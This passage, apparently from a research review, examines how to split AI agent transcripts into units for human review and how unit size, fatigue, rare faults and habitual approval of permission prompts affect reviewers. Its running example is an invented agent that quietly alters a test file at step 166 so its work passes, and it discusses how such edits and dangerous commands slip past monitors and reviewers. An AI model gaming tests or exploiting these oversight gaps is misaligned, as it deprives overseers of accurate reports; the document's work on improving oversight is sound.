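GPT-3 matched people's boundaries better than shuffled boundaries did, though only narrowly in "Monkey in the Middle". It also marked far too many boundaries in the two longer stories. Asking it for long events reduced both the number of boundaries and their distance from people's.

Michelmann and colleagues report that GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than the average person was (0.249 against 0.302 for "Monkey in the Middle", where lower is closer). That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the measure favors anyone who marks few boundaries. By the study's figures, "Tunnel Under the World" has more than 400 sentences, and marking no boundaries would have scored under 0.08, much better than GPT-3 did. Listeners varied widely in how many boundaries they marked, from 3 to 86 in one session with "Pieman". The comparison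 with shuffled boundaries doesn't have this problem, because shuffling keeps the number of boundaries the same.

Newer models should do better. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) applied a very similar prompt, asking for "large" events, to GPT-4 and Llama 3. But having a model copy a transcript of 420,000 tokens word for word would be slow and costly, and GPT-3 sometimes strayed from the text when the excerpts were longer.

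*FileGram* (2026) avoids the copying. It works on records of file-system activity, which resemble an agent's log much more than a story does. The program turns each event into a line of about 50 characters, and a language model reads the lines and marks where the focus shifts. The program keeps at most four boundaries, so a record has at most five units, and it merges any unit of fewer than three events into the one before. The model then writes a title and a short summary for each unit. For the billing run, 240 such lines would come to only 12,000 characters. The line for step 166 might record only that the agent edited a test file. That is enough to place a boundary, but a reviewer couldn't judge the edit from it.

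### Letting the agent declare its own boundaries

The agent can also mark boundaries while it works. Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, told coding agents to state their hypothesis about the cause of the problem and restate it whenever it changed. Each statement starts a new unit. The statements averaged 52 tokens and added about 10% to what the agents wrote.

Wei tested whether these units were coherent by deleting the statements from the transcripts and asking a model to match each unit to the hypothesis behind it. The model matched 49.5% correctly, compared with 43.1% for units of equal length in the same runs and 20.8% by chance, so the declared boundaries were only modestly better than arbitrary ones. Moving all the boundaries two messages earlier appeared to make the matching slightly easier, so an agent may change direction slightly before announcing it.

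Wei also tried to find the boundaries by reading. In 13 runs with the statements hidden, Wei placed 62 marks and found 24 of the 40 declared boundaries to within one step. Placing 62 marks at random would have found 11.5 on average. Knowing what the boundaries were supposed to represent may have helped Wei, but unfamiliarity with the code must have made the task harder. A fixed rule that cut each time the agent ran tests did no better than chance. This is some of the only evidence from real agent transcripts on where a human reader sees boundaries, and it comes from one person.

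Declarations might help with the edit at step 166. To justify it, the agent would have to adopt a new hypothesis, that the test's expected value is wrong. A new unit would then start at the edit, under a claim that contradicts step 52. But if the agent changed the test without comment, or described the edit as tidying up, the edit would still fall in the middle of a unit. The instruction to declare hypotheses also has to be given before the run, so it can't help with existing transcripts.

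### Remedies for bad cuts

Text can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the agent's purpose. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) found that average surprisal jumps from about 1 just before the end of a sentence to about 7 just after it, so a program that cuts at surprising tokens will make some of its cuts simply because a sentence has ended. Adding up surprisal over a whole step can also give long, routine output a higher score than a short, surprising command. A routine log of 2,000 tokens at 1 bit each totals 2,000 bits, while a surprising command of 50 tokens at 10 bits each totals only 500.

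Averaging removes the effect of length, but many easy tokens can hide the informative ones. *TRACER* (2026), which scores conversations between agents and users for the risk of breakdown, therefore drops function words and structural tokens before it averages. A program could also score only what the agent wrote. That would exclude random file names, but also the error trace at step 163, where the threshold placed its only correct boundary.

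Bayesian surprise is the more principled remedy. *The Metastable Mind* (2026), a review of research on events and brain states, also favors it over surprisal as an account of boundaries. But to compute it, a program needs beliefs to revise. These could be probabilities for each phase of the work, but then someone has to define the phases, which using surprise was supposed to make unnecessary.

**Bursts of cuts.** With a threshold of 2.5 bits, the ten steps of the billing run have cuts at steps 161, 163, 164 and 167, which leaves the error trace in a unit by itself. A minimum length prevents such short units, but it can keep the wrong cut. If every unit must have at least five steps, counting from step 159, the program rejects the cut at 163 because it comes one step too soon. It then accepts the cut at 164, which separates the trace from the agent's response.

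Keeping the highest peak in each neighborhood is safer. If the program keeps a cut only when no step within two places has a higher surprisal, the cuts at 163 and 167 remain. *EASE* (2025) similarly divides video from robots and other embodied agents at peaks of an entropy measure within a sliding window.

**Boundaries that follow the content can produce very unequal units.** Wei's declared units had a median of about 8,900 tokens, but a tenth of them had 44,000 or more. At the reading speed used earlier, a reviewer would need about 27 minutes for the median unit and more than two hours for each of the longest tenth. A program can merge short units, as in *FileGram*. It can also set a maximum length and split any longer unit at its most surprising step, which gives the extra cut at least some basis in the text.

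In the billing example, any γ from 0 to 2.9 gives the same single cut, but only because the trace stands out so much. The trace also raises the threshold for its neighbors. Without the trace, the other nine steps in the window have a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. With γ still at 1, the threshold drops to 2.8, and steps 161, 164 and 167 all become boundaries, though they haven't changed. The moving window in EM-LLM lets the threshold adapt to different kinds of text, but in a stretch where little happens it will place boundaries at trivial differences. A longer window reduces this problem.

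A threshold in fixed units may stop working when the model changes. In *ProCredit*, a standard training method cut the smallest model's entropy from 0.57 to 0.24 nats in tokens 21 to 60 after ordinary tool results. A threshold of 0.4 nats would be below the typical value before training and well above it afterwards.

Liu and colleagues avoid this in *AdaptiveStep* by fixing the share of tokens at which to cut, rather than the threshold. Applied to steps, their 2% would give the billing run about five boundaries, close to the four in the hand-made division. The similarity is a coincidence, because they took the figure from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's estimate of how much human thinking is deep, which has no bearing on how much a reviewer can judge at once. A fixed share also requires cuts in a run where little happens and limits them in one that keeps changing direction. But it lets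 whoever prepares the transcript choose the number of units, so the model determines only where the boundaries fall.

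## How does the size of a unit change a reviewer's accuracy and speed?

The more units a transcript is divided into, the smaller they are on average. Researchers have compared larger and smaller pieces of several kinds of material: clips of simulated robots, summaries of long documents, clerical tasks and changes to code. None of these studies used transcripts from language-model agents, so their results apply here only by analogy.

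### Short clips of an agent's behavior

Some early evidence comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents using human judgments. They showed people pairs of clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A second model learned from the answers to score the agent's behavior, and the agent learned to earn high scores from that model.

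The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average question. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening them further saved little time. With longer clips, judging time rose roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was still roughly proportional to length.

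They also found that longer clips were more helpful for training the scoring model per clip, but less helpful per frame. The value per frame probably falls because one verdict on a long clip doesn't show which part of it was good. Similarly, a reviewer's single verdict on a 40-step unit doesn't show which steps were good.

At the other extreme, the scoring model in the robot tasks would have needed many more comparisons of single frames to do as well as it did with clips. A program supplied the answers in that test, so the problem was how little information a frame contains, not how hard it was for people to judge. People may have struggled with short clips of the game Qbert, though. The agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers, and the paper suggests that short clips of this game are confusing.

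Later work on the same kind of training also avoids very short and very long clips. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of up to 200 steps. A step there is one tick of a simulator, so it isn't comparable to a step in a transcript. Clips of 50 steps were too short to judge the behavior, except in one task where a whole attempt lasted only 50 steps. Much longer clips tend to be harder for the learning method to use.

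*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested seven clip lengths from 1 to 20 steps. Longer clips clearly improved learning in some conditions, improved it slightly in others, and made no difference in at least one. A program supplied these answers as well, so the experiment can't show whether people judge long clips better than short ones.

*SP3O* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for a middle length. Suppose a rater can watch *N* steps in total, in pairs of clips that are *L* steps long:

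number of pairs = N / 2L

A transcript of 2,000 steps can be divided into 1,000 pairs of one-step clips or 50 pairs of 20-step clips for a reviewer to compare. If the clips are very short, the reviewer has to guess what happens afterwards, and extra pairs don't remove the error in those guesses. Longer clips give fewer pairs, so chance has more influence on the result, and the best length balances this error against the error from guessing.

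Only half of this argument applies to someone reviewing a single run. When a unit ends too early, the reviewer also has to guess at consequences, as the model judges in *Counsel* did when they flagged a reasonable intermediate step. But a reviewer who reads the whole run isn't estimating an average from a sample, so fewer units don't reduce reliability in the same way.

### One clause at a time

Written summaries allow a more direct comparison of people's judgements. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) collected judgements of whether 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words, were faithful to the story or biomedical paper they summarized. Under one method, people gave each summary a single score. Under the other, they marked each clause as supported by the source or not, and the score was the share of supported clauses.

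Three people judged each summary under each method. The table shows the average standard deviation of their scores on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Material | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copied wording | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Judging by clause cut the spread by almost half on average, but some of that reduction may not come from easier judgements. Different people used the two methods, and the whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier study. Averaging also cancels out disagreements. If a person's verdicts on single clauses vary by 30 points, the average of 20 independent verdicts varies by 30/√20, or about 7 points.

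Agreement on individual clauses doesn't have this problem. All three people gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses about stories and 74% of clauses about biomedical papers, compared with 25% if they had answered at random. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 for the stories, which is good, but only a moderate 0.53 for the papers, which are probably closer to a transcript.

Close agreement doesn't mean that the judgements are right. Similarly, Newtson's observers who marked small units were more confident but weren't shown to be more accurate. Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate experiment by planting errors in half of the clauses that people judged. People gave the right verdict 93% of the time, but nobody judged whole summaries, so the experiment doesn't show that smaller units made people more accurate.

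A 7% error rate would also be a problem in a long transcript with few faults. If reviewers judged the 240 steps of the invented billing run one at a time and wrongly flagged 7% of the 239 sound ones, they would raise about 17 false alarms and find at most one real fault.

In the same experiment, the median time per clause was 41 seconds overall but 116 seconds for the first five clauses. People sped up as they came to know the story, so they did much of the work of learning the context only once per document. If a manager gave each unit of a transcript to a different reviewer, every reviewer would have to do that work.

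Showing people the relevant passages reduced the extra time they spent at the start. The first five clauses took 60 seconds each when the researchers highlighted the best passages by hand, and 85 seconds each when software chose the highlights. But neither kind of highlight made people more accurate, and the software's highlights didn't make them faster overall. In a questionnaire for five of the people who judged summaries, almost all said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

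Krishna and colleagues also tested whether people could save time by judging a random half of the clauses. Scores from the half put the summaries in much the same order as scores from the full set (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between people's scores grew by 30% to 40%. The researchers warn that judging only half may work less well when errors are rare. In the billing run, a random half of the steps would include the improper edit at step 166 half the time, and both that edit and the note at step 52 only about a quarter of the time.

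Averaging fine-grained judgements can mislead, even when the reviewer has judged every step. With one bad step out of 240, the billing run still scores 99.6%. An average is reasonable for comparing summarization systems, but a single altered test can justify rejecting an agent's work.

People don't always disagree much more about long texts. *ResponseRank* (2025) analyzed people's preferences between texts and found that consensus was only slightly weaker for longer ones (a median correlation of −0.07), although people took longer to judge them. The analysis compared different texts rather than one text divided in two ways, so other differences could hide or exaggerate an effect of length.

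### The same task whole and in parts

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, made a cleaner comparison, because each person did the same type of task both ways. The study randomly ordered the versions and assigned 110 people to one of three types of task:

- **Arithmetic (42 people):** add up ten prices on a receipt, or add one price at a time to a running total.
- **Sorting (28 people):** put seven lines in order of how many odd numbers each contains, or compare two lines at a time while software works out the order.
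- **Transcription (40 people):** write down 30 seconds of speech, or do it in five parts divided at natural pauses.

People made fewer errors when they did a task in parts. For arithmetic, about 10% of totals were wrong when people did the whole task at once and 5% when they did it in parts, according to the study's statistical model. People also found working in parts easier, and 77% preferred it.

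However, it took longer overall. For arithmetic, which meant entering a running total ten times, the paper's text gives the extra time as about 42 seconds, but its statistical model gives about 19 seconds on top of 55.

Transcribing a recording in parts took no longer than transcribing it whole, perhaps because people given the whole recording were already dividing it themselves. They started or stopped the audio a median of five times. Programmers seem to do something similar when they review code. *Modern Code Review*, an online chapter, describes research by Gonçalves and colleagues in which reviewers read small changes from start to finish but broke very large ones into logical chunks. A reviewer given a large unit may therefore divide it anyway, possibly in a better place than the software would.

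The smaller pieces may not fully explain the drop in errors. In the arithmetic task, the running total meant that people didn't have to remember anything between items. In the sorting task, software combined the answers. If the errors fell because of this help with memory, dividing a transcript might not have the same benefit unless the reviewer also has somewhere to keep notes.

These tasks were also easy to reassemble, since ten correct additions automatically give the correct total. Judging a run is different, because a reviewer could judge steps 52 and 166 of the billing run correctly one at a time and still miss the fault. Cheng and colleagues point out that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to divide, and that very small tasks, such as sorting three lines instead of seven, may not benefit from division.

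When the researchers interrupted people with short sums, the whole arithmetic task took longer to finish, but the task split into parts took about as long as it did without interruptions. Across all three tasks, the evidence for this difference between whole tasks and parts was weak (p < 0.10). Still, it suggests that small units suit reviewers who have to fit the work around other things.

The order of small tasks also affects how fast people do them. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found in *Chain Reactions* that people finished simple writing tasks faster after another task of the same type. This is another reason to give a reviewer consecutive units from one run instead of a mix from several runs.

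### How much code to review at once

The best-known advice on the size of a code review comes from SmartBear, which sells code review software. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear summarizes its study at Cisco, where 50 developers did 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code in ten months. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. The company recommends 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the absolute maximum. It also advertises a white paper with the stronger claim that defect density is "almost zero after 400".

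The density of defects found is a poor measure of the hit rate, the share of real defects that reviewers catch. Suppose a reviewer finds four of the five defects in a 100-line change and eight of the ten in a 1,000-line change. The hit rate is 80% both times, but the density falls from 40 defects per thousand lines to 8. Large changes often include renamed, moved or generated code, which may have few defects to find.

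The study's totals make the 400-line limit harder to interpret. Reviews averaged 1,280 lines. If every review had covered 400 lines, they would have covered only a million of the 3.2 million lines in the study, so at least 2.2 million must have been in larger reviews. If reviewers found almost nothing in those, either they missed nearly every defect in two-thirds of the code or much of that code had few defects. The published summary doesn't show which, and it refers readers to the company's book for the statistics and controls. SmartBear's founder told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study covered production code and not an academic setting, so nobody assigned similar code to reviews of different sizes.

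*Modern Code Review* presents the 400-line limit as a rule and supports it with Mariotto and colleagues' 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests. According to the chapter, 66% to 75% of all defects detected in that study were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends partly on how much of the code was in pull requests of this size, so it doesn't show that reviewers are better at finding defects in them.

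Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review one small code change and two larger ones. The researchers had planted defects in the code, so they could measure the hit rate, the share of defects that reviewers caught. It was significantly higher for the small change. However, the larger changes contained different and more complex code, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

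Baum and colleagues also tested each reviewer's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Better working memory was moderately associated with finding defects that require knowledge of several parts of the code, but had almost no association with finding other defects. This supports the idea that large units are hard to review because the reviewer has to connect distant parts.

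### Splitting one change into two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), Di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in a small Java game. The changes combined two unrelated pieces of work, new behavior for an enemy and a reorganization of existing code, and contained three planted defects. Every reviewer saw the same code, but half saw it all in one pull request and half saw the two pieces separately.

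| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |
| Mean time from first to second defect | 263 seconds | 388 seconds | 0.17 |

Splitting the change didn't help reviewers find more defects, and the only reliable difference was that they raised fewer false alarms. Even that result needs repeating, because the study had 14 people in each group and ran several statistical tests. In one false alarm, a reviewer objected that only one class used a method, when other classes in the same family used it too. Splitting may have reduced such mistakes because each change served one purpose.

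Switching from one pull request to the other may have slowed reviewers' progress to a second defect, as di Biase and colleagues suggest. But only six people in each group contributed to that measure, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The result applies best to transcripts in which the agent did two unrelated jobs, because a reviewer can judge each job without seeing the other. The phases of the billing run all serve a single request, so dividing them could separate things a reviewer needs to see together, a risk this experiment didn't test. The change in the experiment was also only 100 lines, and splitting might matter more for a large one.

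### Pull requests in the age of AI-written code

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and recorded whether each changed file was later involved in a bug fix. Files were least likely to be involved in one when the pull request contained around ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. The paper suggests that small changes may give reviewers too little context, while large ones spread their attention too thinly. The data come from ordinary work rather than an experiment, so they can't show that size caused the difference.

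Rahman and colleagues report that each additional file in a review reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Ten extra files would multiply the odds by about 0.4, lowering a 20% chance of a comment to about 9%. They also cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed code and were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

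The evidence that ten files is the best size is much weaker. More than half of all files later needed a bug fix, so a later fix is a crude sign that a reviewer missed something. Very small pull requests may also be urgent repairs to files that break often, which would give them a high rate of later fixes however well people reviewed them.

AI has made the question more pressing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of significant lines per human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes that received a timely review fell.

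The size of a change helps predict how much work its review will take. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used simple features, such as the size of the change and the types of files, to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would need the most effort. Checking the 20% that the model ranked highest would catch 69% of these high-effort pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Ehsani and colleagues in which projects accepted larger agent-written changes less often. The larger changes may have been worse, or reviewers may have found them harder to approve.

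Splitting work into smaller units doesn't necessarily get it accepted sooner. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests weren't accepted or merged faster. Those times include waiting for a reviewer, so they are a poor measure of reading time.

None of these studies gave people the same AI-written code in pieces of different sizes. Ordinary review records may not be able to replace such an experiment, because so much agent-written code has no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and about 4% had reviews only from people. Some reviewers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

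### Is there a best size in the middle?

The time cost of small units is fairly easy to estimate. If a run has *N* steps, each step takes time *r* to read, each unit has *n* steps, and regaining the context at the start of a unit takes time *c*, then:

total time = N × r + (N / n) × c

The first part doesn't depend on the size of the units, and for the billing run it is about 20 hours at the reading speed used earlier. If regaining the context takes two minutes per unit, one-step units would add eight hours, 20-step units would add 24 minutes, and the five phases would add ten minutes. This is a strong reason not to judge every step separately, but making units much larger than 20 steps would save little time. If a new reviewer took each unit and needed half an hour to learn about the run, the 20-step units would add six hours, and larger units would look better.

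Accuracy is harder to predict. A middle size is best only if accuracy falls when units become either smaller or larger, and a study must compare at least three sizes of the same material to show that. Krishna and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and di Biase and colleagues each compared only two. The smaller size had better agreement in Krishna and colleagues' study and fewer errors in Cheng and colleagues' study, but an even smaller size might have done better still or much worse. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the smallest and largest pull requests both had worse results, but pull requests of different sizes contained different code.

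The sizes that worked in these studies vary widely: a second or two of video, a clause, six seconds of speech. This suggests that the best size depends on the task. A unit has to be long enough for someone to understand what is happening and short enough for them to remember how its parts fit together. Both limits depend on the material and on how well the person already knows it.

A limit of 400 lines of code can't be converted into a number of transcript steps to show at once, because a changed line is part of a finished product, whereas a step may include anything from one word of tool output to a thousand lines. The terms "small" and "large" don't transfer either. A typical step in the coding logs described earlier adds about 1,300 words, roughly six times the length of a whole summary in *LongEval*. Much of that is tool output that a reviewer can skim, but a 20-step unit is still far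 larger than anything people judged in these experiments.

The effect of unit size probably depends more on the type of fault than on any general rule. A command that is wrong in itself is hard to overlook in a small unit. When the fault lies in the relation between two distant steps, a small unit can't contain both. In the billing run, a unit long enough to hold steps 52 and 166 would take about ten hours to read. Developers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues spent a median of 84 minutes on all three changes, and even in this much shorter review, working memory made a difference to finding defects of this kind.

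## How do fatigue and repetition affect a reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who judged the invented billing run one step at a time would give 240 verdicts, and almost all of them should be favorable. Reviewers can do badly over a series like that for at least three reasons, which people often lump together as fatigue. Attention may decline the longer someone works (the vigilance decrement). People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they have just started work (the prevalence effect). And when requests for a decision arrive constantly, people may respond out of habit, a form of alert fatigue. These problems need different remedies, because a rest might restore a reviewer's attention but won't make faults more common.

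### Decline with time on task

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces vigilance research back to Norman Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after about half an hour. In one well-known version of the task, the signal is a clock hand that jumps two positions instead of one.

A falling hit rate can mean that observers have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or only that they have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers:

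d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ is sensitivity, and c is the criterion, which rises as the reviewer becomes more reluctant to report. Suppose a reviewer starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so d′ is about 2.1. If the hit rate falls to 65% and the false alarm rate to 4%, d′ is still about 2.1 and only the criterion has risen. If the hit rate falls to 65% but the false alarm rate stays at 10%, d′ drops to about 1.7.

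Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to report what they see. Klein and Feltmate think that both can happen, but that some reported losses of sensitivity are artifacts. When observers hardly ever raise a false alarm, their false alarm rate has no room to fall, so growing reluctance looks like a loss of sensitivity. Observers may also stop paying attention for a while and report nothing. A reviewer who did this would give a verdict on pages of the transcript that they hadn't really read.

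The criterion may shift because people adjust to how often signals appear. They tend to expect too many at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, part of the decline over time comes from learning that faults are rare, and rest wouldn't reverse that part.

The best evidence from real work suggests that judgement doesn't inevitably decline over a long session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used records of 360 experts who examined breast X-rays from 1,069,566 women. The experts' rate of detecting cancer didn't change over up to 200 women in a row, which is about two hours of work at the median speed of 36 seconds each. The share of women they recalled for further tests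 fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two experts examined the same women in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so differences between the women can't explain it.

These experts set their own pace and could stop when they felt tired, so the result may not apply to reviewers who have to keep going. In an earlier Norwegian study, radiologists also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, but they detected about 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases. Flagging fewer cases is harmless only if nearly all the cases that reviewers stop flagging are sound.

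Very long shifts seem to worsen judgement. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of a shift. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts.

A reviewer would have to spread the twenty hours of reading in the billing run over several days. The reviewer also has to connect step 166 with step 52, whereas each mammogram is a separate case. Tiredness might impair memory of earlier steps more than it impairs spotting a tumor, but none of these studies tested that.

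### More misses when faults are rare

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in artificial baggage scans. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People could miss rare targets for several reasons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three: people may give up searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or be less drawn to things that look like targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention. People may also get so used to answering "no" that they press the button too soon, which would be more a problem of habit than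 of searching.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases as a single set. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, where cancer is rare.

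People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it rarely appears. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to see, but *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment in which researchers swapped which of two kinds of target was rarer and kept the total number constant. People missed more of whichever kind was rarer at the time.

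A reviewer is therefore more likely to miss the edit at step 166. Even someone who finds small faults in agent transcripts every day may be poor at noticing an improperly altered test if altered tests are rare.

### Automatic responses to frequent requests

Hospital software interrupts clinicians with reminders and drug warnings, most of which they override. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for the overrides, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians that covered about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort into useful and useless. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

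The results favored overload as the explanation. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop in the rate. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders, and that one was for flu vaccination, which is seasonal.

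This study compared clinicians but didn't assign how many reminders each received, so those who received more may also have received less useful ones. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't check which ignored reminders deserved attention. They cite another study in which the response rate to one type of alert fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitization may still happen in other settings.

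Clinicians habitually dismiss warnings and agent users habitually allow actions, so both let things continue as they would have without the interruption.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of these actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

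An experiment in the later article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Any of the three effects could have caused that fall. Testers who had answered 50 prompts had been working for longer, had seen almost no dangerous requests, and had got used to clicking. They may also have clicked fastest from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was testing manual approval against its own product. Tiredness can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

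Poor prompts probably make review worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear (some reports fit both). A prompt to run a setup script, for example, doesn't show what is in the script. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time, and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry.

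Developers have responded mainly by having agents ask for permission less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing, which confines commands to an isolated environment, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Auto mode goes further by allowing file reads and edits within the project and sending riskier actions to a model that can block them. That model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic found that an earlier version of the model missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions.

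The edit at step 166 changes a file inside the project, so it would go through without reaching that model. Under manual approval the user would at least see a prompt, but it would probably look like the prompt for any other edit. Someone would have to catch the edit in a later review.

### When each reviewer's load doubles

Reviewers' workloads have also grown. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

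The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

This may be automatic approval, but a reviewer can also read carefully and have nothing to add, especially if an automated reviewer has already pointed out the problems. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though a defect like the altered test might go unnoticed for months. Reviewers also weren't more lenient with AI-written work. Compared with other pull requests of similar size, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human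 review to merging.

### What unit size does to each effect

The table shows how three ways of dividing the billing run would change the reviewer's task. It counts the edit at step 166 as the only fault and uses the reading speed from earlier sections.

| Units | Number of verdicts | Share of units with the fault | Average reading time per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 240 | 0.4% | 5 minutes |
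| Windows of 20 steps | 12 | 8% | 1¾ hours |
| Five phases | 5 | 20% | 4 hours |

Small units therefore probably encourage automatic approval and make faults seem rarer, while large units require longer unbroken reading. This is an inference from studies of other kinds of work, none of which measured these effects while varying the size of transcript units.

The inference is weakest for rare faults. A larger unit is more likely to contain a fault, but it also gives the reviewer more to search, and faults are just as rare per page. If people adjust to how often faults turn up as they read, changing the unit boundaries won't help. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, showing people half of each display at a time didn't reduce the prevalence effect.

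There is slightly more evidence on whether people approve requests automatically. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A plan covers many actions at once, so people may think harder about fewer, larger decisions. However, plans are also easier to understand than raw commands, and users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger.

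Even a medium-sized unit, such as a 20-step window, takes more than an hour and a half to read. Mackworth's observers, who were watching a clock, began to miss signals after half an hour. Reading a transcript is more varied than watching a clock, so half an hour isn't a limit for reviewers, but they will need to be able to pause partway through a unit without losing their place.

### Breaks and session limits

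In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate also describe a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Evidence from real workplaces gives less support to strict limits on working time. In a study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, airport baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time detected about the same share of simulated threats as screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose when to take a break. The breast-screening experts raised more false alarms just after a break but did not detect more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the expert chooses.

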